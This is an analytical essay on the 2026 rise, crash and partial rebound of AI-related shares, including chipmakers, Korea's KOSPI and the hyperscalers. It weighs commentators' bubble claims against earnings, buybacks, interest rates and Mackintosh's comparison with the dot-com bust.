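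Banks and fund managers earn more when clients stay invested, which is a reason to give their reassurance slightly less weight. Noble and Llewellyn-Smith, who predicted a bust, also worked for investment firms, so they had a financial interest too.

Investors had known for weeks that chip shares were crowded. In Bank of America's June survey, 80 percent of fund managers named semiconductors as the most crowded trade, the highest figure in the survey's history, according to Barchart. This supports the positioning explanation, but it isn't evidence that the shares were worth their price, since trades also become crowded in bubbles.

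In late July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *'A lot of panic around the AI investment'* that a chip slump was pushing the Nasdaq toward a correction. On the same day, Meisler (2026) observed in *Wall Street Couldn't Stop Talking About Semiconductors* that people who had shared cheerful charts of chipmakers' earnings were now predicting a "head-and-shoulders" top, a price pattern that some traders take as the end of a rise. Meisler suspected that the data might not support the new gloom. Contrarians reason that once everyone is pessimistic, most of those who want to sell have already done so. That reasoning can help to time a rebound but not to predict how long it will last.

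### Microsoft and Meta report

Microsoft and Meta published their results after trading ended in New York on 29 July. MacroBusiness published its verdict a few hours later, but the page's time stamp shows that it was last edited before the results came out. The results were therefore a fair first test of the claim that the bubble was in chips and not in the companies buying them.

Meta's revenue rose 28 percent to $60.8 billion, slightly more than analysts had expected, according to XTB's *Chalk and Cheese* (2026). Its expenses rose 55 percent to $42 billion, and its net income fell 14 percent to $15.8 billion, well short of the forecasts of $18.8 billion cited in Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses* (2026). These figures imply that Meta's operating profit dropped from about 43 percent of revenue to 31 percent in a year.

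Meta's free cash flow was only $784 million, Nusca (2026) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that it had fallen 91 percent. Meta still raised the low end of its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to $130 billion and kept the high end at $145 billion. With so little cash left over, it would have to pay for any large increase from savings, borrowing or higher profits. Microsoft also spent much more, but its profit rose, and it kept its plan to spend about $190 billion.

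| Company | Results | Spending plan for 2026 | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 22 July | Cloud revenue up 82% | Raised from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion | −7.1% the next day |
| Meta, 29 July | Revenue up 28%, net income down 14% | Bottom of range raised, now $130–145 billion | −6% to −10% after hours |
| Microsoft, 29 July | Profit up | Unchanged at about $190 billion | About +2% after hours |

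Wittenstein and Vlastelica had described a tacit agreement under which investors tolerated lavish AI spending as long as revenue kept rising, and argued that it was breaking down. The three companies' share-price moves fit that argument. Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans and their shares fell, even though their revenue was growing quickly, while Microsoft kept its plan unchanged and its shares rose. Three companies are too few to prove a rule, and Meta's poor profit would probably have hurt its shares anyway.

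The results were reassuring for chipmakers in the short run because none of the three companies cut its plans. The spending test still showed no sign that the bubble had burst.

They gave less support to the idea that hyperscalers' shares had never been part of the bubble. Nusca wrote that America's best businesses were "turning into utilities". Investors usually pay less for each dollar of a utility's profit than for a software company's, because a utility has to keep investing in equipment to grow. If hyperscalers are becoming more like utilities, their old share prices may also have been too high. By mid-July Microsoft's shares had already fallen 31 percent since June, as much as Samsung's.

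Llewellyn-Smith could reasonably reply that a share can fall by a third without ever having been in a bubble, and that Microsoft and Meta were trading well below their usual multiples of profit. But many chip shares also looked cheap by that measure, with Micron at about six times expected profits. Llewellyn-Smith therefore needs a reason to distrust profit forecasts for chipmakers while trusting those for hyperscalers. Memory makers' abnormal margins are a reason to doubt their forecasts, but not necessarily those of every company that sells chips.

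### Friday's rebound and the "dead cat"

On Friday 31 July the KOSPI rose 18 percent to 6,595.45, which implies a close of about 5,590 on Thursday, 39 percent below the June record. OptionStrat's *The KOSPI Meltdown* puts Thursday's low at 40.9 percent below the June high. Whether the market crossed the 40 percent threshold for a crash therefore depends on the prices compared. From the end of June to the end of July, the index fell 22 percent, its worst month since the global financial crisis, according to Lee and Cha (2026) in *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*.

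Friday's close was only 2.4 percent below Monday's, the last before the two-day crash. The long-term prospects of Korean memory makers are unlikely to have collapsed on Tuesday and recovered by Friday, so much of the crash probably came from forced or panicked selling, as Bloomberg had argued. The leveraged funds would have amplified the recovery too, since they have to buy after a rise. However, the Nasdaq rebounded just as quickly in April 2000 and still fell to a new low in May.

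MacroBusiness' *The AI dead cat arrives* (2026) appeared that same Friday. Llewellyn-Smith had last edited it before Seoul opened, so the headline was not a response to the 18 percent jump. A dead-cat bounce is a short recovery within a longer decline. Nobody can identify one until prices fall again, so the headline was a forecast.

The TME text below it gave the opposite view. It began "The washout is largely complete" and described shares as "deeply oversold". According to the text, hedge funds, small investors, leveraged ETFs and CTAs (funds that follow price trends by rule) had all cut their positions sharply, much of the forced selling was over, and a meaningful rebound had become easier. Most of this matches the view of Garrett at Goldman Sachs.

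The text of the 30 July post was also closer to Bloomberg's view than to the post's headline. TME wrote that the question was "no longer how far the unwind can go" but whether enough excess had gone, which is what a trader asks when thinking about buying. If enough has gone, forced selling has run its course and prices can recover. Bloomberg meant roughly the same by "overdone", and neither passage argues that AI shares will stay down.

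Bloomberg and MacroBusiness can both be partly right about what the unwinding showed. Suppose investors without loans think a share is worth $100, and buyers using borrowed money drive it up to $140. When lenders demand their money back, forced sales push the price down to $85, and it returns to $100 once those sales end. Bloomberg would be right that $85 was too low, and MacroBusiness would be right that $140 depended on borrowing. The share would have gained 18 percent from its low but remained 29 percent below its peak. The KOSPI finished July in almost the same position, 28 percent below its June record. Its rebound was good evidence that prices had fallen too far that week, but it could not show whether the June prices had been justified.

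TME, which claimed that most of the forced selling was over, was also more optimistic than some people who rejected talk of a bust. Lale Akoner, an analyst at the broker eToro, told Lee and Cha that July was "a textbook example of what happens when a crowded trade meets leverage". Akoner did not consider it a "wholesale collapse in the AI investment case", but thought investors would need more than a few days to cut their borrowing and expected sharp swings in chip shares for months.

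Individual Korean investors had put about 78 trillion won ($54.2 billion) into KOSPI shares in May and June. On Friday they sold a record amount as the market rebounded, while foreigners and institutions bought.

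## The rebound and MacroBusiness's retraction, August to mid-October

MacroBusiness took back its verdict on 4 August, five days after declaring the AI bubble "done". Llewellyn-Smith headlined the new post "The bubble reflates" and began it with "Lol. Never call a bubble top." As in July, the post's analysis came from The Market Ear (TME).

Llewellyn-Smith withdrew less than the joke suggests. The headline's reference to reflation still implies a bubble, so he kept the claim that AI shares were overpriced and dropped the claim that their rise had ended. The post's opening also did not address the argument that the bubble was in chips and not in the hyperscalers buying them. The TME passage fits that argument quite well, since it described chip shares as "hammered" while software, the largest technology companies and the broader indices had held up. TME added that such a gap rarely stays so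 wide for long, but it could close through a recovery in chip shares or a fall in everything else, which are very different outcomes for an investor.

The retraction was about as hasty as the verdict, because prices had given Llewellyn-Smith little reason to change course. *KOSPI jumps nearly 4% as AI investment sentiment improves* (Lee, 2026) reports that the KOSPI rose 3.76 percent on 5 August to close at 6,598.26. It must have closed at about 6,360 on the day of the retraction, 30 percent below its June peak. American chip shares had risen 8.3 percent in the last two sessions of July, but the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was still 23 percent below its record of 22 June, according to *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026) from the Chinese site 金融界 (JRJ). The Nasdaq made much bigger gains than that in 2000 and 2001 before falling to new lows.

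"Never call a bubble top" is still a defensible rule, though it is not much help to anyone deciding when to sell. In Greenwood and colleagues' study, prices often kept rising before a crash, so a person can without contradiction believe in a bubble and refuse to say when it will end.

### Which shares got back to their June highs

By early October, the American market as a whole and Nvidia had recovered from July, but the chip index had not. In Seoul, Samsung and SK hynix were still far below their June prices at the end of August.

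| Index or share | Late-July closing low | Later price | Gain from low | June high regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | about 10,450 | 13,217.82 on 6 October | 27% | Not by then (10% below) |
| KOSPI | about 5,594 | 6,820.02 on 31 August | 22% | Not by then (25% below) |
| SK hynix | about 1,322,000 won | 1,678,000 won on 25 August | 27% | Not by then (at least 33% below) |
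| Samsung | about 207,000 won | 257,000 won on 25 August | 24% | Not by then |
| Nvidia | – | about $239 on 5 October | – | Yes, with a record close on 5 October |
| Nasdaq Composite | – | 27,599.79 on 6 October | – | Yes, by 5 October |
| S&P 500 | – | 7,818.95 on 6 October | – | Yes, with a record close on 6 October |

The chip index fell to an estimated 10,450, probably on 29 July. This estimate is based on 财联社's *费城半导体指数，即将重回技术性牛市* (2026), which reports that the index closed at 12,399.38 on 12 August and needed to reach 12,536.99 to be 20 percent above its recent low. Combined with 金融界's percentages, the estimated low implies a June record of about 14,700 and a largest drawdown of about 29 percent, well short of the 40 percent threshold for a crash.

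By October the chip index had risen more than 20 percent from its low, which by market convention starts a new bull market. But after a fall of 29 percent, a gain of 20 percent still leaves an index 15 percent below its peak. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) gives the index's level on 6 October as 13,217.82, by which point it had regained about two-thirds of the points it lost.

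Nvidia closed at a record high on Monday 5 October, with a market value near $6 trillion, according to *6 Billionen in Sicht* (2026). Bannon (2026), in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Jumps 2.1%*, gives a price of $238.90 that day. AMD, the other big designer of AI processors, set a record during trading on 6 October. Because both companies were at records while the whole index was still 10 percent below its June level, the index's other chipmakers, including Micron, must have been down more than 10 percent on average.

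SK hynix shares were worth a third less in late August than in mid-June, according to the prices in Lee (2026), *KOSPI edges higher despite US tech headwinds*. Samsung shares, at 257,000 won, were barely above their price just before the two-day crash of 28 and 29 July, and they had already fallen a long way from their June high before the crash.

This split counts against the idea that investors had lost faith in AI. If they had, Nvidia should have been one of the last shares to recover. The split fits better with explanations specific to memory chips, whether investors feared Chinese competition or thought profit margins were too high to last. But Nvidia also had less to recover, since it had fallen far less than Micron by mid-July.

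The S&P 500 had hardly fallen. It stood at 7,811.60 in mid-August, according to the prices shown with Bleeker (2026), *Korean Stocks Rally Again Overnight*, within 0.1 percent of its October record. The Nasdaq had fallen further. It set a new high on 5 October, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism*, and a day later it was 2 percent above its 2 June record.

### Most of Seoul's rebound came in one day

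The KOSPI jumped 18 percent on Friday 31 July, its largest one-day gain ever. SK hynix gained 29.95 percent and Samsung 26.81 percent. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally*, wrote that the rally had erased the previous three sessions' losses of 29.9 percent for SK hynix and 19.34 percent for Samsung.

Both figures come from adding the daily percentages. SK hynix had actually lost about 27 percent, and it needed to gain about 37 percent to return to Monday's price. It closed on Friday at 1,718,000 won, still below Monday's price of about 1,816,000, but Samsung made up its loss. 윤 (2026) calculated in *코스피 사상 최대 17.91% 폭등…SK하이닉스·삼성전자 이끈 역사적 반등* that the KOSPI recovered 86 percent of its loss.

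The KOSPI rose 3.4 percent over August, finishing the month at 6,820.02. More than four-fifths of its gain since the low had come on Friday 31 July. SK hynix shares fell to about 1,500,000 won on 19 August, and it took a large share buyback to bring them back close to their 31 July price.

Trading was volatile even though the monthly figures were calm. On 25 August the KOSPI fell more than 4 percent in the morning but closed up 0.68 percent. By 20 August the exchange had triggered its sidecar, a temporary halt on program trading, 49 times that year.

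### The end of forced selling

Mixo Das, who covers Asian shares at JPMorgan, told clients on 31 July that Korean shares had become attractive. He estimated that the leveraged ETFs had effectively finished cutting their positions and that hedge funds had reduced their borrowing by about 90 percent. The note came out on the day prices jumped, so it was more an explanation of the rebound than a prediction.

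There is some direct evidence that forced selling had pushed prices down. 金融界 reported that Situational Awareness, the hedge fund run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls. The fund had invested in Sandisk, whose shares rose 858 percent in the first half of the year and lost almost half their value in July.

Seoul's prices also moved as this explanation predicts, jumping suddenly and then changing little over the following month. Foreign investors bought a net 7.22 trillion won of shares on 31 July and institutions 1.18 trillion, while individuals sold 8.25 trillion. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, thought many holders were waiting to sell into any rebound to recover their losses, which would also help keep prices flat.

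The end of forced selling cannot explain why American chip shares kept rising for two months. The chip index gained roughly 17 percent between the end of July and 6 October.

### Results and orders

Lee attributes the 31 July rally partly to strong cloud results from Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's part is doubtful because it had published its results before trading began in Seoul on Thursday 30 July, and that day the KOSPI gave up a gain of more than 5 percent and closed lower.

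The results reported on 11 August are a more likely explanation for the rise. CoreWeave, which rents out computing, Super Micro, which assembles servers, and Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centers, all reported strong figures. The next day Sandisk rose about 6 percent, Micron 5 percent, SK hynix's American-listed shares 9 percent and Nvidia about 3 percent. Seoul's KOSPI index rose on 13 August for a fourth straight session, according to Lee (2026), *Chip rally lifts KOSPI 3.56% in 4th straight gain*. A mild American inflation report on 12 August also pleased investors, so the three companies' results don't account for the whole rise.

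Dan Kemp, founder of the investment consultancy Portfolio Thinking, told Cailian Press (财联社) that because these companies install and connect chips, their results are a good guide to final demand for chips. He was much less sure who would pay for it. CoreWeave had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $31–35 billion to $35–39 billion, but raised its revenue forecast by far less. Its net interest bill for the quarter was $640 million, five times its adjusted operating profit of $128 million.

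Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, lowers operating profit but uses no cash, so CoreWeave could still have had the money to pay its lenders. But it could not also have replaced its aging chips without more borrowing or more customers. A chipmaker's sale to CoreWeave is real revenue, but the next sale depends as much on lenders as on demand for AI.

Super Micro had taken more than $60 billion of new orders in the quarter to June. Kemp doubted such totals because customers can cancel or postpone orders, and suggested treating a backlog as a range of possible outcomes rather than as income already earned. Bordoloi's case for Google Cloud's backlog has the same weakness. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management was more optimistic and took the results as proof that AI investment was spreading to more kinds of company.

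Industry sales give the best evidence that demand held up. The Semiconductor Industry Association put worldwide chip sales in September at $172.58 billion, up 146.8 percent from $69.93 billion a year earlier, as EconoTimes reported in *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). Third-quarter sales were 24.1 percent higher than second-quarter sales. The crash in share prices evidently did not lead customers to cut their orders, though many of the orders behind these sales must have been placed before the crash.

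The same figures are indirect evidence that rising memory prices were a cause. Chip factories take years to build, so when sales more than double in a year, much of the growth probably comes from higher prices and a shift toward expensive AI chips. That benefits memory shareholders but also puts them at risk if prices disappoint. In July, a small shortfall in DRAM prices had already hurt SK hynix badly.

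By October, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was planning a large increase in chip supply for 2027, Marvell had raised its revenue forecast for 2028, and Alphabet had signed a deal for 3,590 megawatts of electricity. American imports of capital goods rose 4.4 percent in August, and analysts expected technology companies' third-quarter profits to be 66.5 percent higher than a year earlier. These figures come from The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). The Associated Press's *US stocks rise to a record* (2026) also attributes the October stock record to expected profits.

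Some coverage of the record pointed to oil instead. Oliver Pursche of Wealthspire Advisors argued that steadier oil prices reduced fears of inflation, which lowered bond yields and lifted shares. That may well explain the rise on 6 October, but it is a poor explanation for two months of gains in chip shares, because the Federal Reserve had recently raised interest rates and the 30-year government bond yield was still near its highest since 2002.

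### Companies buying their own shares

After trading ended on 19 August, SK hynix announced that it would buy back and cancel 40 trillion won of its shares. It also promised shareholders at least half of its cumulative free cash flow. The next day its shares rose 12.73 percent, Samsung's rose 9.49 percent and the KOSPI rose 5.89 percent, according to Lee (2026), *KOSPI surges 5.9% as chipmakers rally on shareholder returns*. The announcement addressed one of the complaints about the company's July conference call.

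Buybacks supported Korean share prices, according to trading records. On 31 August foreigners, institutions and individuals were all net sellers. The KOSPI opened 2.58 percent lower but closed 0.46 percent higher because companies bought a net 1.57 trillion won of shares, as Lee (2026) reported in *KOSPI reverses losses as Samsung, SK hynix buybacks lift sentiment*. Without those purchases the index would very likely have fallen.

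A buyback gives each remaining share a larger claim on future profits but leaves the company with less cash. It is weak evidence about demand for memory. SK hynix could easily afford the 40 trillion won, which was about two-thirds of its operating profit in the second quarter alone. Whether the buyback was a good use of the money depends on whether such profits last, which investors had been arguing about since July.

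SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, also made his first purchase of SK hynix shares just before the rebound. Lee thought this had supported sentiment. Chey spent about 4.9 billion won, less than a thousandth of what foreigners bought on 31 July, so any effect came from the signal to investors rather than the amount he bought.

### Warnings that continued through the rally

Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer of ValueWorks, said in early August that chip shares might rebound strongly but were unlikely to lead the next stage of the bull market. He was right about the rebound. The evidence on leadership is mixed, since Nvidia and AMD reached new highs but the chip index as a whole lagged the S&P 500.

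The most detailed warning came in September from James Reilly, a senior economist at the British research firm Capital Economics. He examined eight groups of market indicators and found most of them at or near the levels that had preceded earlier stock market peaks, according to iXBT.com's *Экономисты обеспокоены тем, что «пузырь искусственного интеллекта» вот-вот лопнет* (2026). Companies were issuing far more shares and debt, a few technology giants made up an unusually large part of the market's value, and expectations for profit growth had become unstable. Capital Economics concluded that this looked like the late stage of a bubble, but did not call a crash inevitable.

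To judge how worrying a resemblance to past peaks is, one also needs to know how often the same readings appeared when no peak followed. Greenwood and colleagues made that comparison for share issuance, which makes it the best supported of Reilly's signs. The SpaceX and Alphabet sales alone gave 2026 plenty of issuance.

The market's strength was concentrated in the largest companies on 6 October, the day of the October record. On the Nasdaq exchange, 182 shares hit one-year lows and only 61 hit one-year highs, by The Straits Times' count. The S&P 500's larger companies did better, with 23 highs and two lows. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at UBS, wrote in a note that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed" but also expressed strong conviction in AI's growth, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

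A narrow rally is more fragile than a broad one, because fewer companies have to disappoint for the index to fall. But it does not mean the companies leading it are overpriced, since small firms may have suffered more from expensive oil and loans. In October, the International Monetary Fund warned that AI-related assets could fall if investment or profits disappointed, and that borrowing and concentrated holdings could make the fall worse.

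### Back to July's prices

Investors who acted on Bloomberg's 29 July column, which called the sell-off overdone, did well for a while. The chip index probably hit its closing low that day, and it gained 27 percent over the next ten weeks. Investors who waited for Das's note on 31 July and bought Korean shares at that day's close were up 3.4 percent a month later.

American chip shares then fell for eight straight sessions, which Reuters called their longest losing run since October 2008. By 16 October the chip index had dropped 15.7 percent to 11,137.29, only about 7 percent above its July low. TSMC had reported revenue growth of 41 percent only days earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). The S&P 500, which Troise and Veiga described as "hovering" near its record on 12 October, lost only 1.6 percent between 6 and 19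 October. The gap that TME had expected to close had reopened. On 19 October the chip index recovered slightly to 11,316.34, almost exactly where it had finished July.

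## The second fall and the renewed argument, October to December 2026

Strong results had helped AI shares recover in August. At the end of October, weak results sent them down again.

An early warning came on 9 October, when a Deutsche Bank team led by Binky Chadha stopped recommending that clients hold more technology shares than usual and said a sharp reversal was possible. By 26 October, when MacroBusiness' *Is the AI crash over?* (2026) praised the call, the largest growth and technology companies had lost 7 percent. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) described disagreement on Wall Street over whether the latest warnings were real. One person it quoted did not know whether interest rates had already reached the "breaking point" or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point.

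### Alphabet, Amazon and Intel report

The last week of October started well for the industry, when Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale showed soaring revenue. Then the large listed companies reported their results. Lang and Uberti (2026) called what followed a "reality check" in the Wall Street Journal article *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*.

Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent on Thursday 29 October, their worst day on record. Growth in its search advertising had slowed, partly because people were using "AI mode", which answers questions directly instead of offering a page of links and ads. In July, the shares had dropped because Alphabet was spending so much on AI. This time the problem was that an AI product people liked was hurting the business that pays for the data centers. That is harder to fix than overspending. Alphabet can build less, but if it withdrew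 AI mode, some users would probably switch to a rival's chatbot.

Amazon reported after trading ended that day. Its free cash flow had plunged and its revenue missed forecasts.

Intel fell 29 percent on Friday 30 October, also a record, after forecasting a long slowdown in personal computer sales because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. High memory prices were now hurting buyers, whereas in July investors had worried that falling prices would hurt SK hynix and Micron. Intel's forecast is therefore poor evidence that demand for AI was weakening, and if anything suggests the opposite. Investors still sold chip stocks across the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* reported the one-day loss, most of which must have come from companies other than Intel.

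The Nasdaq Composite had its worst day since June and finished its worst month in more than a year.

### The vote on data centers

American voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress in the first week of November. They also voted to restrict data centers in at least 46 of roughly 50 local and state ballot measures on the subject. On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent, its worst day since March 2020, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost more than 12 percent, according to *Why the AI Selloff Got It Wrong* (Remsburg, 2026). The next day, *Насколько опасен обвал акций в сфере ИИ?* (Зайвый, 2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, said the fall could be a passing reaction to politics or a sign that investors had lost faith in the industry.

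Louis Navellier, who edits an investment newsletter, was certain it was the first. He called the selling "totally irrational" and blamed computer-driven trading. His reasons are worth considering, but Remsburg's employer, InvestorPlace, sells Navellier's newsletter and had a presentation of his to promote that week.

Navellier argued that politicians need the tax revenue from data centers. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which by its own account has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, they paid $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026, or 39 percent of the county's budget. The incoming governor of Texas had campaigned on pausing new approvals but reportedly said that projects with permits could go ahead, and Navellier thought these would include the ones opening in 2027 and well into 2028. President Trump could veto anything drastic from Congress, and no analyst had cut a forecast.

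The tax argument is good. The veto is less reassuring, because it does nothing about state and local limits, which were the purpose of the ballot measures. Even if 2027 is safe, that year accounts for little of a chipmaker's value. If its payouts grow 5 percent a year and investors want a return of 8 percent, about 95 percent of the share's value comes from payouts more than two years away. Analysts were also slow in 2000, when their forecasts for technology profits didn't start falling until September, six months after the Nasdaq's peak.

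Remsburg also drew a comparison with 1995, when a Republican Congress fought President Clinton, the internet buildout continued and the S&P 500 gained 34 percent. But the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in July 1995, whereas in November 2026 traders put the chance of a rate increase at its December meeting at 82 percent.

Prices rebounded on Friday, and by Monday morning the Nasdaq 100 was up another 3 percent. Remsburg thought higher borrowing costs were a bigger danger than the ballot measures, but only for weaker companies, since the hyperscalers were "funding most of their buildout from free cash flow". That can't be right as written, because free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for its buildout. The European Central Bank found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most of the hyperscalers, and that they were increasingly borrowing to fill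 the gap, with some of the debt kept off their balance sheets.

### Anthropic's share sale and the worst week since 2020

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after the largest initial public offering in history, bigger than SpaceX's in June. That week the Nasdaq fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Newsweek, 2026). Lenta.ru's *Панические распродажи акций в США объяснили* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Goldman Sachs's panic indicator had reached nine out of ten.

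Rapley had argued in July that giant share sales could drain money from other shares. The timing fits his argument much better in November than it did for SpaceX in June. But three other things happened in the same few weeks, and each is enough to explain a good part of the fall.

Interest rates were rising. Ten-year US government bonds paid close to 5 percent, and investors who can get that without risk want more from shares. Under the formula for a share whose payouts grow forever, a company growing at 5 percent loses 14 percent of its value when the required return rises from 8 to 8.5 percent, while one growing at 3 percent loses 9 percent. Fast growers lose more because more of their value comes from payouts far in the future, so AI shares should fall further than the market even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

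Lawmakers were investigating how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China despite American export controls, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into possible accounting issues at the company. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent in the week of Anthropic's debut, even though the company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier.

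The chip inquiry matters to shareholders because Nvidia would also lose customers elsewhere in Asia if export controls were tightened. But it is hard to explain the whole loss this way. If $40 billion a year of Nvidia's sales had been reaching China through other countries and all of it stopped, Nvidia would lose less than a tenth of its revenue at the latest quarter's pace.

The third cause was that Alphabet and Amazon had reported bad results only three weeks earlier. Croucher concluded that investors that week were judging how companies pay for AI more than the technology itself. That seems right about interest rates and debt, but it leaves out search advertising, where investors were reacting to AI's effect on an existing business.

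### The Journal's comparison with 2000

On Sunday 22 November, the Wall Street Journal published James Mackintosh's column *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* Mackintosh (2026) listed big technology companies that have been around since the dot-com years and compared how far each had fallen from its high in 2000 and in 2026.

| Company | High to end of 2000 | 2026 high to about 20 November |
|---|---|---|
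| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate Technology | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall is 52 percent in the first column and 51 percent in the second. Mackintosh thought nobody could tell from these numbers alone in which of the two years a bubble had burst.

The table's figures are striking partly because of which companies it includes. It can only include companies that survived, and the dot-com companies that went bankrupt fell much further, so the first column understates how bad 2000 was. The second column omits Alphabet and Meta, which weren't listed in 2000, and also Microsoft and Amazon, which were. None of those four had fallen nearly as far as Intel. The Nasdaq as a whole also followed a different pattern from the seven companies. It had lost more than half its value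 by December 2000, while on 4 December 2026 it was 12 percent below its close of 6 October.

Mackintosh's figures also cover only the first stage of the dot-com crash, so if 2026 does resemble 2000, the worst may be still to come. Cisco is down 52 percent in the table but had lost almost 90 percent by October 2002. Someone who bought it at the end of 2000 had still lost more than three-quarters of their money by then.

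He saw one big difference from the dot-com bust, which led to a recession that dragged down industries unrelated to the internet and set off another deep sell-off in 2001. In 2026 the American economy was still growing. But the 2001 recession began in March, twelve months after the Nasdaq's peak, so the lack of a recession in November 2026 is only weak evidence that one won't follow.

In both years, the losses were concentrated in part of the market. Utilities and makers of household staples rose more than 40 percent in 2000 while technology fell, and the S&P 500 ended that year almost 15 percent below its high. In 2026 health care shares had gained 24 percent since late April, and the S&P 500 was 12 percent below its intraday high.

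### How far a share has fallen depends on where one starts

Three writers gave three different losses for Oracle within a week, and all of them may be right.

| Share | Since the start of 2026 (Baker) | From its 2026 high (Mackintosh) | From an earlier record, to 17 November (JRJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 48.1% | 60% | about 65% |
| Intel | 39.0% | 64% | – |
| Nvidia | 32.7% | 48% | about 35% |
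| CoreWeave | 44.8% | – | more than 73% |

Oracle's share price peaked in 2025 and reached a lower peak in 2026. It had lost about half its value since the start of 2026 and about two-thirds since the 2025 peak. For Nvidia, the end date matters more. The 35 and 48 percent declines are both measured from its October record, but the 35 percent figure runs only to 17 November, before the worst of that week.

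The fall from the highest peak is the fairest measure for a claim about a burst bubble, because the claim is that prices at the top were wrong. The fall since January is a fairer measure of what most shareholders lost, since few of them bought at the top. The two measures can differ widely. Intel, for example, must have risen by about 70 percent between January and its high, and then fallen below its January price.

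### The "mini-bubble"

The Russian site 3DNews, which had said in July that it was too early to speak of a crash, took the idea of a "mini-bubble" from Mackintosh's column. On this reading, a smaller, faster bubble in data centers and their equipment had burst, but there was no single bubble in everything connected with AI.

*WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives the column's two main examples. Micron's share price nearly quadrupled in three months and then fell by more than half. CoreWeave's more than quadrupled after its 2025 initial public offering and then fell back to the offering price. Another summary, *WSJ нашла сходство между падением акций ИИ-компаний и крахом доткомов* (Шафирко, 2026), adds the mania for memory shares in South Korea, where individuals bought with borrowed money.

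These do look like small bubbles. By Mackintosh's figure, Micron had fallen 53 percent but was still worth nearly twice what it had been before its spring run, so people who had owned it for a year were well ahead, and the losses fell on those who bought late. This pattern differs from that of a share that stays overpriced for years. The idea of small bubbles also resembles Llewellyn-Smith's claim in July that the bubble was in the chips and not in the hyperscalers buying them, though the mini-bubble includes companies such as CoreWeave that buy chips and rent them out.

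However, the bubble was "mini" only in the number of companies involved. Nvidia alone had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value since October, and by 21 November Alphabet had passed it to become the world's third most valuable company. Even if Mackintosh is right, the damage could spread beyond those companies. Falling share prices could lead companies to invest less in AI, which would hurt equipment makers, energy suppliers and their lenders. Shareholders who feel poorer may also spend less.

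### Baker's case that the bubble was deflating

The American economist Dean Baker was pleased that the bubble was deflating. In "The AI Bubble: Deflating Fast" (Baker, 2026), published on 23 November, he argued that a bubble sends money to the wrong places, much as bad central planners would, and that the harm grows the longer it lasts. He would have preferred it to burst a year earlier.

Baker thought the bubble was now deflating because of how customers were financing their chips. Nvidia had invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centers. If Nvidia guarantees a $10 billion loan and the borrower spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $10 billion of sales but must repay the lender if the borrower can't. Its revenue then partly reflects how much risk it is willing to take. Baker thought these arrangements had supported the whole AI economy and might not survive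 the regulators' attention.

He also expected Nvidia to lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue from chips that reached China. Oracle was in a worse position than the other hyperscalers because it had no hugely profitable business to fall back on, and its bonds had yields typical of companies at risk of default. Neoclouds, the younger firms that rent out computing, had similar problems.

Baker wrote that Huang had gone and that a successor might not continue the financing deals, but the board reinstated Huang the same day. The concern about the deals still applies, because Nvidia now promised to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting customers. If Nvidia means this, some customers will have to find other lenders or buy fewer chips.

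Baker acknowledged that hyperscalers' share prices did not fit his argument that these companies might escape largely unhurt because canceling data centers would save them a lot of money. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners had a similar view, that slower spending would free up cash and make the boom last longer. If investors agreed, the shares should hold up when a slowdown looks more likely, but in the week of Anthropic's debut Meta fell 12.6 percent, Alphabet 10.3 percent, Microsoft 7.5 percent and Amazon 7.4 percent. One reason may be that hyperscalers also sell computing to AI developers. A slowdown would cut their costs, but it would also threaten the backlogs that Bordoloi had admired in May.

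Baker said there was "still much more to go" but allowed for a partial recovery. He gave no estimate of what any of the companies were worth, so it is hard to tell how much more he meant. The financing argument is strong for Oracle, CoreWeave and some of Nvidia's sales, but weaker for Microsoft, which could pay for its data centers itself for years.

### Why Perkins distrusted good news

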